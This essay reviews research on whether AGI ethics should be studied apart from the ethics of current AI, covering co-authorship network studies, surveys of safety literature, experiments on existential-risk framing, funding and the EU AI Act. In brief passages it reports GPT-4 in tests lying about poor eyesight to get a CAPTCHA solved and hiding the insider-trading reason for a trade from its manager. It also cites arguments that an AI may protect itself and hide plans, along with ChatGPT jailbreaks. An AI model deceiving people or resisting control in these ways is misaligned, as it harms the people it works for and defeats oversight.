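Although AGI research and narrow AI share many methods, the ethical writing about them may still be divided. The best evidence comes from comparisons of two neighbouring fields, AI safety and AI ethics. AI safety is research on keeping AI systems reliable and under human control, and it grew partly out of worries about existential risk. AI ethics here means research on fairness, privacy, accountability and other social effects of AI. The division between these fields is a poor match for the division between writing about AGI and writing about current systems.

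### Measuring a division

Researchers can use publication databases to draw a co-authorship network, in which each author is a point and a line, or tie, joins two authors who have written a paper together. They then sort the authors into groups and count how many ties join authors in the same group. Homophily is the tendency of people to form ties within their own group.

The share of ties inside groups can mislead, because some of them would be there by chance. Newman, in *Mixing patterns in networks*, corrects for this with an assortativity coefficient:

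r = (observed share − expected share) / (1 − expected share)

The observed share is the fraction of ties that join two members of the same group. The expected share is what that fraction would be if authors kept the same number of ties but chose their partners at random. If r is 0, authors form ties within their group as often as they would by chance. If r is 1, every tie is inside a group. A negative r means authors favour partners from outside their group.

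An invented network has 1,000 ties, with 600 inside group A, 300 inside group B and 100 between the groups. Each tie has two ends, so group A has 1,300 of the 2,000 ends, or 0.65, and group B has 700, or 0.35. If the ends were joined at random, a tie would have both ends in A with a probability of 0.65² and both in B with a probability of 0.35². The expected share of ties within groups is therefore 0.4225 + 0.1225 = 0.545. The observed share is 0.90, so r is (0.90 − 0.545) / (1 − 0.545), or about 0.78.

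Suppose the invented numbers were instead 900 ties inside A, none inside B and 100 across. The observed share of ties inside groups would still be 0.90, even though members of B would write only with members of A and so would not be a separate group. B would have only 0.05 of the ends, so the expected share would rise to 0.905 and r would fall slightly below zero.

An r of 0.78 would be high. Newman found 0.621 for race among heterosexual partners in a 1992 San Francisco study, and 0.586 for American college football in the 2000 season. College teams play mostly within their conferences, which are based mainly on geography.

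A high r shows that authors mostly write papers with others in their own group, but not why they do so or whether the groups do different work. The football teams, for example, mostly play within their own groups, yet they all play the same sport. Nor does r measure what authors read, since two people can study each other's work closely for years without writing a paper together.

### Safety and ethics at twelve conferences

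The largest study of this kind is by Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. They collected 102,329 papers published between 2020 and 2025 at twelve venues for machine learning, language processing, and AI ethics and security. They then selected and classified papers in three steps:

1. They kept papers that contained at least one of 114 safety keywords, such as "reward hacking" and "jailbreaking", or 102 ethics keywords, such as "algorithmic bias" and "surveillance technology". This left 11,831.
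2. A language model read each title and abstract and decided whether the paper was mainly about AI safety or AI ethics. This left 6,442.
3. They divided the number of safety keywords in each paper by the total number of keywords from both lists. A score of 1 made it a pure safety paper, 0 a pure ethics paper, and anything in between a mixed one.

The second step was necessary because keywords alone let in too many irrelevant papers. In a test on 225 hand-labelled papers, the keywords found 91% of the safety papers and 80% of the ethics papers, but their false positive rates were 41% and 56%. The language model did much better, agreeing with each of two human judges on more than 90% of a sample of 120 decisions.

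There were 2,874 papers on safety and 2,959 on ethics, and only 609 were mixed. Roytburg and Miller scored each author by combining the scores of that author's papers, and dropped anyone with a single paper. Of the remaining 4,564 authors, 1,233 were pure safety, 1,003 were pure ethics and 2,328, or 51%, were mixed. So just over half of the authors with more than one paper had used some of the vocabulary of both fields.

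Even so, Roytburg and Miller report that 83.1% of ties were within a group. Of the ties involving a safety author, 73.5% were with another safety author, and the equivalent figure for ethics authors was 68.2%. They do not report r, but their percentages are enough to calculate it. They imply that out of every 100 ties, about 47 were between safety authors, 36 between ethics authors and 17 across the two groups. The expected share of within-group ties is therefore about 0.51, and r is about 0.66, slightly higher than Newman's figure for race in San Francisco.

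Roytburg and Miller describe the 83.1% as collaborations between authors who work exclusively on one side. But under their definitions, a pure safety author and a pure ethics author can never have written a paper together, because that paper would have to contain no ethics keywords and no safety keywords, and every paper in the study contains at least one. If the count covered only pure authors, no collaborations would cross between the groups. Roytburg and Miller must therefore have put mixed authors into one group or the other, presumably according to which keywords those authors used more. The 83.1% then describes collaborations between people who lean the same way, many of whom have worked on both subjects.

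The method itself also creates some homophily, because an author's score depends partly on papers written with the co-authors the study compares them to. Two people who wrote two papers together, and nothing else at these venues, will always have the same score, whatever the papers are about. Roytburg and Miller tested their result by randomly shuffling the labels among authors, but this does not remove the problem, because shuffling breaks the link between authors and their papers. The 83.1% figure probably overstates the separation, though measuring by how much would require a new classification.

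Their other measures show less separation. In a second network, where two papers were tied if they shared an author, 71.2% of ties were within a group, which gives an r of only about 0.40. Safety papers were tied to ethics papers slightly more often than to each other. Roytburg and Miller attribute the difference to a few "bridge" authors who publish on both sides.

They also counted the co-authorship links separating researchers from one another. Within five links, 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs were connected, compared with 21.5% expected if the labels were random. But only 15.0% of pairs of ethics authors were connected that closely, so a typical ethics author was a little easier to reach from the safety side than from elsewhere in AI ethics. Part of the distance between safety and ethics authors therefore comes from how scattered the ethics authors are.

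Roytburg and Miller also conclude that the link between the safety and ethics fields is fragile because it depends heavily on a few people. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the fields, and the top 5% lie on 88.1%. When they removed the 400 best-connected authors, the share of ties inside groups rose to 90.7%.

However, the shortest-path figures are weak evidence of a divide. When the labels were shuffled at random, the top 1% of authors still lay on 52.9% of the paths and the top 5% on 86.4%. Most of this concentration would exist even if the "safety" and "ethics" labels were meaningless, because a few prolific authors connect much of the network.

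The study left out journals, most company technical reports, and preprints, which are papers posted online before review. These gaps matter a lot for AGI ethics because a philosopher who writes about the rights of a future AGI is more likely to publish in a journal or a book than at a conference on language processing. The study therefore provides little evidence about the kind of writing that Graham examined.

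In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh looked instead at what the papers say, and sorted them by how they dealt with the division between safety and ethics. They classed 95.4% as "disengagement". Of the other 163 papers, 72 showed "compartmentalised coexistence", in which the two sides share a venue without addressing each other's points. Another 59 tried to bridge the division, and 32 were openly confrontational. Ethics papers were more often confrontational, while safety papers more often showed coexistence or bridging.

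Most research papers address a narrow problem and don't discuss neighbouring debates, so the 95.4% alone doesn't show that safety and ethics are unusually divided. For example, a paper on measuring bias in a hiring program may have no reason to mention one on stopping a chatbot from revealing its instructions. To show an unusual division, one would need the same figure for two fields that nobody considers divided.

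### What the safety literature is about

None of these figures shows a division between AGI ethics and the ethics of current systems, because much safety research is about current systems. Roytburg and Miller's safety keywords include "existential risk" and "shutdown problem", but not "AGI" or "superintelligence". They also include "prompt injection", a way of tricking today's chatbots with hidden instructions, and the ordinary words "testing" and "validation".

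The instructions for the language model were similar. They gave a method for making language models produce less harmful content as an example of safety, and they listed the moral status of AI under ethics. So a paper on how to stop a bank's chatbot from insulting customers would probably count as safety, and a paper on whether it would be wrong to switch off a conscious AGI as ethics. Treating "safety" as work on AGI and "ethics" as work on current systems would therefore misclassify both papers.

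To measure what safety research covers, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, sorted 383 papers, almost all peer-reviewed, by the kind of risk each addressed. They searched two large databases for papers on AI or machine learning that used words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and added others by following references from 11 influential works. They then read and filtered the results to reach the final set.

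The largest category was noise and outliers, which covers problems such as a program misclassifying photographs because some training labels were wrong. Other large categories were the lack of ways to monitor a system and mistakes in specifying what it should do. The smallest of the eight categories, undesirable behaviour, included the few papers that directly discussed existential risk, along with mathematical work on machines that tamper with their own rewards. In *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, Kasirzadeh (2025) writes that only "a very small fraction" of the papers reviewed dealt explicitly with extinction. About two thirds of all the papers proposed or tested a practical remedy.

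The review probably understates how much safety writing is about AGI. "Robust" is a common word in statistics, so searching for it brings in papers by engineers who may never have thought of themselves as safety researchers. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that they left out online forums such as LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, where people who worry about AGI do much of their writing. The search also ended in November 2023, before much of the field's recent growth. A review of forum posts from 2026 might well reverse the proportions. But for peer-reviewed work up to 2023, it is clearly wrong to treat "AI safety" as another name for AGI ethics.

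How divided the literatures appear also depends on how safety is defined. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) consider the simple view that a project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harms caused by AI systems. They argue that this view conflicts with how safety researchers and organisations tend to talk about their field. Under this definition, research on biased lending programs would be safety research, and many of the ties that Roytburg and Miller counted as between groups would be within one group.

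### Whether one concern crowds out the other

Part of the tension between the two fields comes from the charge that talk of distant dangers distracts people from present ones. Hanssen and Nichele also made this charge about AGI. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 *Nature* editorial that urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". If the charge is right, the two kinds of ethical writing compete for the same limited attention, even when their authors ignore each other.

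Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this on the public in three online experiments in 2024. Of the 10,800 participants, 1,500 were in Britain and the rest in the United States. One group read five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about immediate harms, a third about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ only in content. Participants then rated whether AI could cause several possible effects, how likely those effects were and how serious they would be.

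Headlines about existential risk made people more inclined to think AI could cause a catastrophe, raising the average rating on a five-point scale by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Concern about immediate harms did not consistently fall. In the first experiment, people's rating of how capable AI was of causing such harms rose slightly, by 0.18 points. In the third, every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them.

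One result suggested that reading about existential risk distracts people from immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the large number of hypotheses. In the third experiment, with 4,800 participants, the estimated effect was slightly positive, so the drop in the second may well have been chance.

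The experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make ordinary people care less about bias or job losses. They are much weaker evidence about critics' usual complaint, which is about money, talent and politicians' time. A participant can give two dangers a high rating without having to choose between them, but a minister with little time or a foundation with a fixed budget does have to choose. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on human-like AI, also notes that the experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

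There seems to be more argument than data on whether talk of existential risk distracts institutions from present harms. Critics say, for example, that such talk leads to hype and investment, which then draw attention away from those harms. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues reply in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) that ChatGPT may have caused both the investment and the talk, and that more investment would not necessarily mean less work on present harms. These doubts are reasonable, but they don't show that institutions are free of distraction. Someone would have to follow budgets and legislative agendas over several years to find out.

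The same experiments offer a little evidence that the subjects differ, at least in the public's mind. Hoes and Gilardi analysed which ratings tended to rise and fall together, and found that existential and immediate risks formed separate clusters. But the public may separate subjects that experts have good reason to study together, as patients may do with heart disease and diabetes.

### Careers, funding and venues

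Two groups of researchers can stay apart because of their jobs. Safety researchers have built their own professional community, largely outside universities. *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, a study by Ahmed and colleagues, describes how web forums, career advice, forecasting and prize competitions hold that community together. A student might read about superintelligence in a university club, get career advice from the same network, and later post research on its forums.

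*Math for AI safety* (2026), an invitation to mathematicians, shows how self-contained the AI safety field has become. It directs newcomers to mentoring programmes, institutes with long fellowships, the field's own meetings and several funders. A mathematician could follow these suggestions from a first project to a permanent job without attending FAccT, the leading conference on fairness and accountability in AI.

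Funding reinforces the division. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that one foundation, Coefficient Giving, has committed more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups concerned with powerful AI. The article also notes that American federal agencies have shown little interest in funding research on alignment, the attempt to make AI act in accordance with human values, which leaves researchers dependent on a few donors. Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder, so the outlet has no obvious interest in criticising the AI safety field.

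Many safety researchers post their work online partly because they expect AGI within a few years and consider three months too long to wait for a conference decision. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, has collected the reasons that researchers outside universities give for avoiding mainstream venues. One was "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me." Others said that they did not know how to write such papers or were too busy. None of these reasons concerns whether the ethics of AGI is a different subject from the ethics of a hiring program. People who avoid conferences are also missing from Roytburg and Miller's network, so the social distance between forum writers and AI ethicists may be greater than the network shows.

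Training creates further barriers. In *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17. Those with a technical background collaborated less across disciplines than the others and valued research with human participants less. Many respondents were short of time, money and access to participants, and some described pressure from mentors or institutions. Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through a conference that brings the two fields together, so their sample probably under-represents researchers who work in only one of them.

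Co-authorship also depends on status. Barnes, Ellis-Einhorn and colleagues (2026), in *Edge interventions can mitigate demographic and prestige disparities*, mapped the ties among 5,670 computer science professors in the United States. Professors at highly ranked departments were usually near the centre of the network, while women, members of minority racial groups and people whose parents had not been professors were often further out. A co-authorship network therefore reflects who had access to whom as well as shared interests.

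This could produce two literatures on a single question. Suppose a chatbot rejects a loan application and gives a false reason. A safety researcher at a non-profit in Berkeley might study the model's internal workings to find out why its explanation did not match its calculations, and post the result on a forum. A law professor in Amsterdam might ask what explanation the applicant was owed, and present the answer at FAccT. They would use different terms, never meet, and be classed as a safety author and an ethics author, although the applicant needs both answers.

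The division may also reflect a real difference in subject. Some researchers surely work apart because one is interested in human extinction and the other in housing discrimination, and they would have little to discuss even if they shared an employer. Co-authorship data cannot separate this reason from the others. If a foundation offered generous grants for projects with one leader from each field, r would probably fall within a few years, even if what an AGI could do and how banks treat their customers stayed the same.

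## Whether separate research would justify a separate ethics

Even if AGI research were siloed, with its own employers, funders and methods, Graham would still have to explain why that allows anyone to study and judge AGI ethics on its own. One way to test that inference is to look for technologies where the research and the ethical debate are divided differently.

### Shared tools and shared questions

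In gene editing, the same research has led to separate ethical debates. Doctors can treat sickle-cell disease by removing a patient's blood stem cells, altering their DNA with a tool called CRISPR, and returning them to the body. The Chinese researcher He Jiankui used the same tool on human embryos, and in 2018 he announced the birth of twin girls.

CRISPR can edit both a patient's blood cells and an embryo, but the two uses raise different ethical debates. An adult patient can consent to treatment and won't pass the changes to their blood cells on to children, whereas an embryo cannot consent, and the person who grows from it may pass the changes on. Many countries therefore permit the first kind of editing and forbid the second. The debates overlap, since CRISPR can cut DNA in the wrong place in either kind of cell. But the main difference is who has to live with the consequences, which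 has nothing to do with how laboratories are organised.

A separate ethics therefore does not require separate research, so the strong evidence that AGI research and narrow AI share methods does not rule out treating AGI ethics on its own.

Separate research is not sufficient to justify a separate ethics either. In the early 1970s, mathematicians at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, invented public-key encryption, which lets people exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a secret key. GCHQ kept the work hidden until 1997, but American academics also invented the method and published it in 1976 and 1977. The two groups had different employers and learned nothing from each other. Yet the question of whether the police should be able to read encrypted messages is the same for both groups' work.

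Likewise, two companies that have never heard of each other may each build a program that ranks job applicants, and both would have to ask whether the program is fair and who should answer for its mistakes. If OpenAI and a small team from the AGI conference each built an AGI, both would have to ask who should control it.

A supporter of Graham could reply that AGI research differs from narrow AI research in its substance as well as its institutions. Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, quotes a "core hypothesis" from Goertzel, who says many AGI researchers accept it. The hypothesis is that creating broad intelligence that generalises well is "qualitatively different" from creating narrower intelligence. Even if that is true, it is a claim about engineering, not about what the makers of either kind of machine owe to other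 people.

Technical differences can still affect ethics in a more limited way. Hanssen and Nichele contrast symbolic AI, which represents relationships explicitly, with neural networks. If a symbolic program represents nurses as female, a programmer can find the offending link and correct it fairly easily. A neural network can learn the same bias from its training data without storing it in any one place a programmer could inspect. The unfairness is the same, but the ways to detect and correct it differ. An AGI with an unfamiliar design might similarly need new methods of inspection but not new principles of fairness.

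Siloing would also affect what governments could do without causing too much harm. A government could halt AGI research without disrupting a hospital's software if that research shared nothing with the rest of AI, but the same ban could disrupt the software if it runs on a model whose maker is also developing it towards AGI. Ethicists have to consider such harms, so Graham's factual claim is relevant to them, but it doesn't give AGI ethics a subject of its own.

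### Better reasons for a separate debate

A stronger case for separate treatment starts from what an AGI might do or be. The most prominent reason is possible extinction. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, bases the case for taking this risk seriously on three premises:

1. It is possible to build a machine vastly superior to humans in the abilities needed to take over the world.
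2. People can achieve this in the not-too-distant future.
3. Unless people ensure that the machine's goals fit human values, it may develop very different goals and put them before human welfare.

He supports the third premise with two further ideas. The orthogonality thesis is that almost any ultimate goal is compatible with any level of intelligence, so a highly intelligent machine could have making paperclips as its only goal. The instrumental convergence thesis is that almost any ultimate goal gives a machine reason to protect itself, gather resources and hide plans that people would try to stop.

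Müller and Cannon object that a sufficiently intelligent machine should be able to work out that killing people to make paperclips is wrong. Häggström replies that this confuses facts with values, since a machine could know what people consider wrong without caring. His reply is a good answer to the claim that intelligence guarantees good behaviour, but it is weaker as a prediction, because showing that a dangerous machine is possible does not show that companies are likely to build one. Häggström accepts that the third premise is unproven but thinks it would be foolish to ignore it.

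None of the premises depends on where AGI researchers work or publish. Even so, the possibility of extinction may not justify a separate debate about AGI. Baum observes that people concerned about humanity's long-term future care about AI only because it might affect that future. They have to divide their attention among AGI, nuclear war and global warming. They have as much reason to debate AGI alongside other possible catastrophes as alongside other machines.

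A related reason is that some harms from AGI might be irreversible. A bank can withdraw a biased lending program and compensate at least some of the people it harmed. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* argues that some events fairly likely within our lifetimes would have extremely persistent effects, and its examples include institutions enforced by AGI and a global concentration of power. Human governments depend on officials who retire, die or change their minds. A government that relied on obedient machines might lose that source of change, and later generations might be unable to correct its mistakes. This risk justifies more caution than ethicists normally apply to software, even if survival is not at stake.

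A third reason is that the machine itself might have moral status. Most writing on current systems treats AI as something that can harm people. If a machine could suffer, people could also wrong it, for example by copying it a million times and making every copy do unpleasant work. But moral status need not follow from general intelligence. Most people think it matters whether someone hurts a mouse, even though mice can do few of the intellectual tasks that people can. A machine might do every intellectual task without feeling anything, and a much narrower machine might have feelings. Hanssen and Nichele suggest that having a body affects a system's rights and obligations, and whether a system has a body is also a separate question from whether it is general.

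Finally, AGI ethics lacks cases to learn from, so people who write about it have to rely much more on forecasts, analogies and thought experiments than people who study, for example, lending programs, who can examine refused applications, interview the applicants and read court judgments. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, where nobody has yet set foot.

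Waiting for cases is also risky. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described the dilemma in 1980. People can easily change a technology while it is new, but they cannot yet foresee its effects. By the time the effects are clear, the technology is hard to change. For AGI, the first clear case might also be a disaster. This justifies different methods, perhaps including safety rules that take effect before anyone has shown harm.

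However, the lack of AGI cases makes existing systems more valuable as evidence. Häggström cites two tests of GPT-4. In one, the model tried to get a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out automated programs, and falsely claimed to have poor eyesight. In the other, it made a simulated trade on inside information and hid the reason from its manager. Both incidents were harmless, but an ethicist studying whether an AGI might deceive people should consider them.

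### The worry about muddle

Some people want to separate the debates to improve writing about current systems. Hanssen and Nichele argue that AGI distracts from present problems, but experiments on the public offer little support for this. They also argue that careless talk of "AI" confuses discussion of the systems people already use.

For example, the debate over self-driving cars has often focused on which person a car should hit when a fatal accident is unavoidable. Hanssen and Nichele suspect that making algorithms "ethical" in this sense is often a misplaced concern. They think a greater danger may lie in transferring decisions and responsibility from people to machines without settling who is legally accountable. Thinking about AGI could encourage this mistake, because people who picture the car as an artificial mind will naturally ask about its morals instead of the manufacturer's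 liability.

Hanssen and Nichele give good reasons for specifying which kind of system one means, but they don't show that different people should write about each kind or that a single article cannot cover both. Their argument also depends on a clear line between weak AI and AGI, which was easier to draw in 2019 than it is for today's general-purpose models. Requiring every author to say whether a claim concerns a face-recognition program, a chatbot or a hypothetical AGI would prevent much of the confusion.

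### Four dimensions instead of two camps

Authors have often divided AI ethics into "near-term" and "long-term" issues, with bias and privacy in the first group and AGI in the second. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, argue that these labels combine four differences:

- **Capabilities:** whether research concerns current AI systems or much more advanced ones.
- **Impacts:** whether it concerns immediate effects on society or effects much further in the future.
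- **Certainty:** whether the issues are well understood or speculative.
- **Extremity:** whether researchers consider effects of every size or give priority to the largest.

Each dimension is a spectrum. Capabilities and impacts are about time, whereas certainty and extremity have more to do with researchers' motives. The dimensions are related, since someone looking for the most extreme dangers may have to accept more speculation. But a concern can be near one end of one dimension and the opposite end of another.

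To show what the usual labels miss, Prunkl and Whittlestone ask whether injustice caused by current algorithms could have lasting and irreversible effects on inequality. Suppose many banks use a program that unfairly refuses mortgages to people from certain neighbourhoods. Families who cannot buy homes build up less wealth, and their children inherit less. On the four dimensions, the case looks like this:

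| Dimension | Where the lending program falls |
|---|---|
| Capabilities | At the current end, since such a program needs no new technology |
| Impacts | Across the spectrum, from a refusal today to smaller inheritances decades later |
| Certainty | In between, since auditors can measure refusals but not their effect on grandchildren |
| Extremity | In between, since many people may suffer but humanity would survive |

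Calling the problem "near-term" leaves out its later effects, while calling it "long-term" suggests that it depends on future technology. Both groups could easily give it too little attention. A very advanced system could also have immediate effects. For example, an AGI could put people out of work within weeks of its release.

Prunkl and Whittlestone also show how the two labels make disagreements harder to understand. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni argued against Nick Bostrom's warnings about superintelligence by citing a survey in which few experts expected it soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument did not depend on superintelligence arriving soon. According to Prunkl and Whittlestone, Etzioni and Bostrom really disagreed about how important and feasible it was to work on the problem now, a disagreement that more evidence about dates would not have settled.

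Of the four dimensions, only capabilities concerns the kind of machine. Graham's proposal to treat AGI on its own divides the subject by capabilities alone. That may work for selecting texts, but it is less useful for grouping ethical problems, because a current system and an AGI may raise the same problem of lasting inequality.

### Proposals for working together

Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019) had already called the perceived gap between the two groups a mistake in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*. They argue that people concerned about the distant future should study present issues because today's research directions, policies and collaborations could shape later outcomes. They add that people concerned about the present could benefit from the other group's forecasts and contingency plans. For example, a city about to buy a system to allocate housing would benefit from knowing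 whether the system's abilities are likely to change greatly during a ten-year contract.

Baum proposes redrawing the boundary. He would replace the dispute between "presentists", who want attention for near-term AI, and "futurists", who want it for radically transformative AI, with a contrast between "societalists" and "intellectualists". Societalists want to develop AI for its effects on society, while intellectualists want to develop it for its own sake. He identifies three kinds of work that could benefit presentist and futurist societalists alike:

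- making concern for society a normal part of AI research
- studying technical problems common to present and future systems, such as how to avoid unintended harm
- building expertise and institutions in government that would remain useful as the technology changes

Baum expects the first of these to outlast changes in technology. If researchers who work on medical software learn to consider its social effects, they may keep the habit when the software becomes much more capable. That is plausible, though commercial pressure could weaken the habit when it matters most.

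A bigger difficulty is that almost anyone can claim to be a societalist. Just over half of the AGI projects in the 2020 survey had a stated goal of benefiting humanity. His category could therefore include a company racing to build AGI, a researcher trying to stop that company and a lawyer suing it for discrimination. They may all sincerely want to help society and still agree on very little.

The policy researchers Stix and Maas ask for much less agreement. They borrow the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement" from constitutional law, in which people support the same measure for different reasons. Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, mention audits of algorithms and bans on military uses of AI as possible subjects for such agreements. One supporter of an audit might want to look for racial bias, and another for signs that a model deceives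 its users. Together they could demand that companies give outside auditors access. They might later disagree about which tests the auditors should run first, but by then both sides would at least have access.

Sætra and Danaher recommend ordinary risk management, the method companies use to deal with several dangers at once. Its basic tool is a matrix that plots an event's likelihood against its impact. In their example, extinction is unlikely but would have a very high impact, while bias is extremely likely and has a lower impact. They compare society to a chemical company that must prevent spills this year while preparing for changes that threaten its whole business. The company's managers don't treat these as rival concerns. They can tolerate a risk, reduce it, transfer it to someone else or stop the activity that causes it.

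The matrix makes it easier to see where people disagree. One critic may object to the estimated probability of extinction, while another may accept the estimate but think bias deserves more money. But the method works badly when no one can estimate the probability. With a world population of eight billion, a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction amounts to eight million expected deaths, and a one-in-a-million chance to eight thousand. The choice between these figures could decide the whole ranking, and no past cases show which is closer to the truth.

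Sætra and Danaher also acknowledge that some critics are unlikely to fill in a matrix with their opponents. These critics think that deciding which risks to measure is already a political act, and that even discussing extinction strengthens the companies that warn about it. The two sides may find it easier to agree on a particular law, because the critics would not have to accept their opponents' way of thinking about risk.

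### What shorter timelines change

Most of these proposals assume that AGI is far off. Häggström proposes abandoning the labels "near-term" and "long-term" because he thinks they have become increasingly misleading as many forecasts have shortened. A well-known 2020 analysis by Ajeya Cotra put the median date for transformative AI about three decades away. By 2024, Häggström writes, estimates were often less than ten years, especially around the leading laboratories.

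His argument requires only a reasonable chance of AGI within ten years, even if the short forecasts turn out to be wrong. Given that chance, a government writing rules for AI in hospitals now has to consider AGI, because the rules may still be in force when it arrives. The same hospitals, courts and companies would have to cope with both present systems and AGI. Arguments about future generations also become less important, since people alive today would be at risk. Häggström now thinks that pointing to this risk is a better way to persuade sceptics than appealing to people who may live millions of years from now.

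Shorter timelines remove only the distinction between near-term and long-term dangers. A danger five years away can still be far more speculative and extreme than bias in a lending program. Häggström himself relies on those differences when he argues that extinction deserves attention, and he still distinguishes AI safety from AI ethics by their emphasis.

He also gives a practical reason for the two fields to cooperate, which he takes from the blogger Scott Alexander. Soon after ChatGPT appeared in 2022, users found ways to make it produce racist slurs and instructions for making drugs, although OpenAI had trained it not to. Alexander concluded that people who want less racist AI and people who fear being killed by it have the same problem, because companies do not know how to control their systems. This is persuasive where the harm comes from a failure of control. It doesn't cover harm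 from systems that do what their owners want, as when a bank deliberately uses a program to exclude poor customers or a government uses an AGI to suppress its opponents.

### The case against organising debate around AGI

A more radical objection is that people should not organise debate around AGI at all. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue for something close to this in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*. They say that talk of AGI aggravates six traps:

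- **Illusion of Consensus:** people use the same word and wrongly assume they share a goal.
- **Supercharging Bad Science:** vague concepts lead to poorly designed experiments and claims that nobody can test.
- **Presuming Value-Neutrality:** people present political or ethical choices as purely technical ones.
- **Goal Lottery:** luck or financial incentives lead a field to adopt goals that lack good justification.
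- **Generality Debt:** developers rely on a tool's flexibility to postpone decisions about what it is for.
- **Normalized Exclusion:** many communities and kinds of expert have no part in setting the goals.

The traps of value-neutrality and exclusion matter most for ethics. A definition of AGI has to specify which abilities count, and that choice depends partly on the values of whoever writes it. OpenAI's charter refers to "economically valuable work", which gives little weight to unpaid work such as caring for an elderly parent. An ethicist who adopts the charter's definition without comment has already accepted a view of which human activities matter.

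Exclusion matters because AGI is supposed to affect everyone, while very few people decide what it should do. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues point to the cost of computing power, which keeps even leading universities from competing with large companies. They also complain that people who promise an AI able to replace experts seldom ask the experts, and that journalists often repeat the promise. Tech Policy Press' *Should AGI really be the goal of artificial intelligence research* describes the White House launch of the Stargate data-centre project in January 2025. Masayoshi Son, head of the investment company SoftBank, told President Trump there that AGI was coming "very, very soon" and that artificial superintelligence would be the goal after that. Nurses, teachers and others whose work such machines might change had no comparable chance to say what they wanted.

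Many researchers seem to share some of these doubts about priorities. Salvaggio, a co-author of the paper, notes that 77% of the researchers in the survey on scaling would prioritise AI with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over "the direct pursuit of AGI".

The best reply is that people can debate the ethics of a goal without endorsing it. Opponents of biological weapons still need to discuss who might build them and how to stop them. Several of the world's richest companies say they intend to build AGI, and they will not change their plans because ethicists stop using the word. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues mainly address what AI researchers should aim for, so their argument does not directly imply that ethicists should give up the subject.

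Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also consider improving the definition of AGI instead. Morris and colleagues, for example, propose dividing AGI into levels, much as engineers do with self-driving cars, and discussing the specific risks at each level. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues acknowledge that such efforts might reduce the problems they describe. They reject this alternative mainly because they want many specific goals rather than a single great one, and because they think the term's cultural associations encourage hype however carefully researchers define it.

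This reply to the objection justifies keeping AGI as a topic, but not organising every related question around the term. A paper on whether machines can suffer would often be clearer if it referred to sentience rather than AGI, and a paper on lasting dictatorship could refer to concentrated power. Readers could then judge each argument without first deciding whether the machine counts as an AGI.

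### General-purpose AI in law and official reports

Lawmakers have found a way to regulate some of the same systems without defining AGI. The European Union's AI Act was initially designed to regulate uses of AI, with stricter rules in areas such as hiring and lending. Hanssen and Nichele had argued for this approach in 2019, saying that restrictions should apply to applications, just as governments regulate lawyers and not their word processors. But a general-purpose model has no single application. In 2023, while the Act was still being negotiated, Sætra and Danaher argued that looking only at the area of use was not enough to understand all the risks of AI.

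The final Act, adopted in 2024, keeps the rules about uses and adds rules for general-purpose models. Their providers' duties include documenting how the models work and publishing a summary of the training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test for serious dangers, reduce them and report serious incidents. The Act presumes a model has the high-impact capabilities behind such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

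The examples of systemic risk in the Act's introductory text include harmful bias, disinformation, models that copy themselves and failures to keep a model in line with human intentions. Writers on ethics often discuss these risks in separate debates. The Act may therefore require a company to consider both discrimination and loss of control in the same model, whether or not anyone thinks the model is close to AGI.

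The *International AI Safety Report* also uses general-purpose AI as its basic category. Bengio and colleagues class both loss of control and everyday unreliability as malfunctions. A chatbot that invents a legal case is far less serious than a future system that escapes its operators, but in both cases the system does something its developers did not want. Yet the 2026 edition dropped bias and privacy, even with general-purpose AI as the shared category. People can therefore agree on which systems to study and still disagree about which problems deserve their time.

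The European law and the international report show that AGI and narrow AI can be treated together without agreement on a definition of AGI. The category they share works well now, while the systems with the widest abilities are also commercial products. It would work less well if AGI came from a research programme as separate as Graham supposed. A small team with an unusual design might need far less computing power than the Act's threshold. The European Commission can designate models below the threshold as having systemic risk, but someone would first have to notice that the team's model was dangerous.

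## How to compare AGI ethics with the ethics of current systems

Graham's study describes in detail what people argue about AGI ethics, but it compares engineers with philosophers, both writing about AGI. To show how AGI ethics differs from the ethics of current systems, a comparison would also have to include what people argue about current systems.

### Graham's 81 texts

Graham called the first group "technicians", meaning people in fields such as computer science, electrical engineering and physics. The second group came from philosophy and neighbouring disciplines such as theology and anthropology. He searched the database where he thought each group would start looking, which was Engineering Village (over 20 million articles) for the technicians and PhilPapers (about 2.2 million books and articles) for the philosophers.

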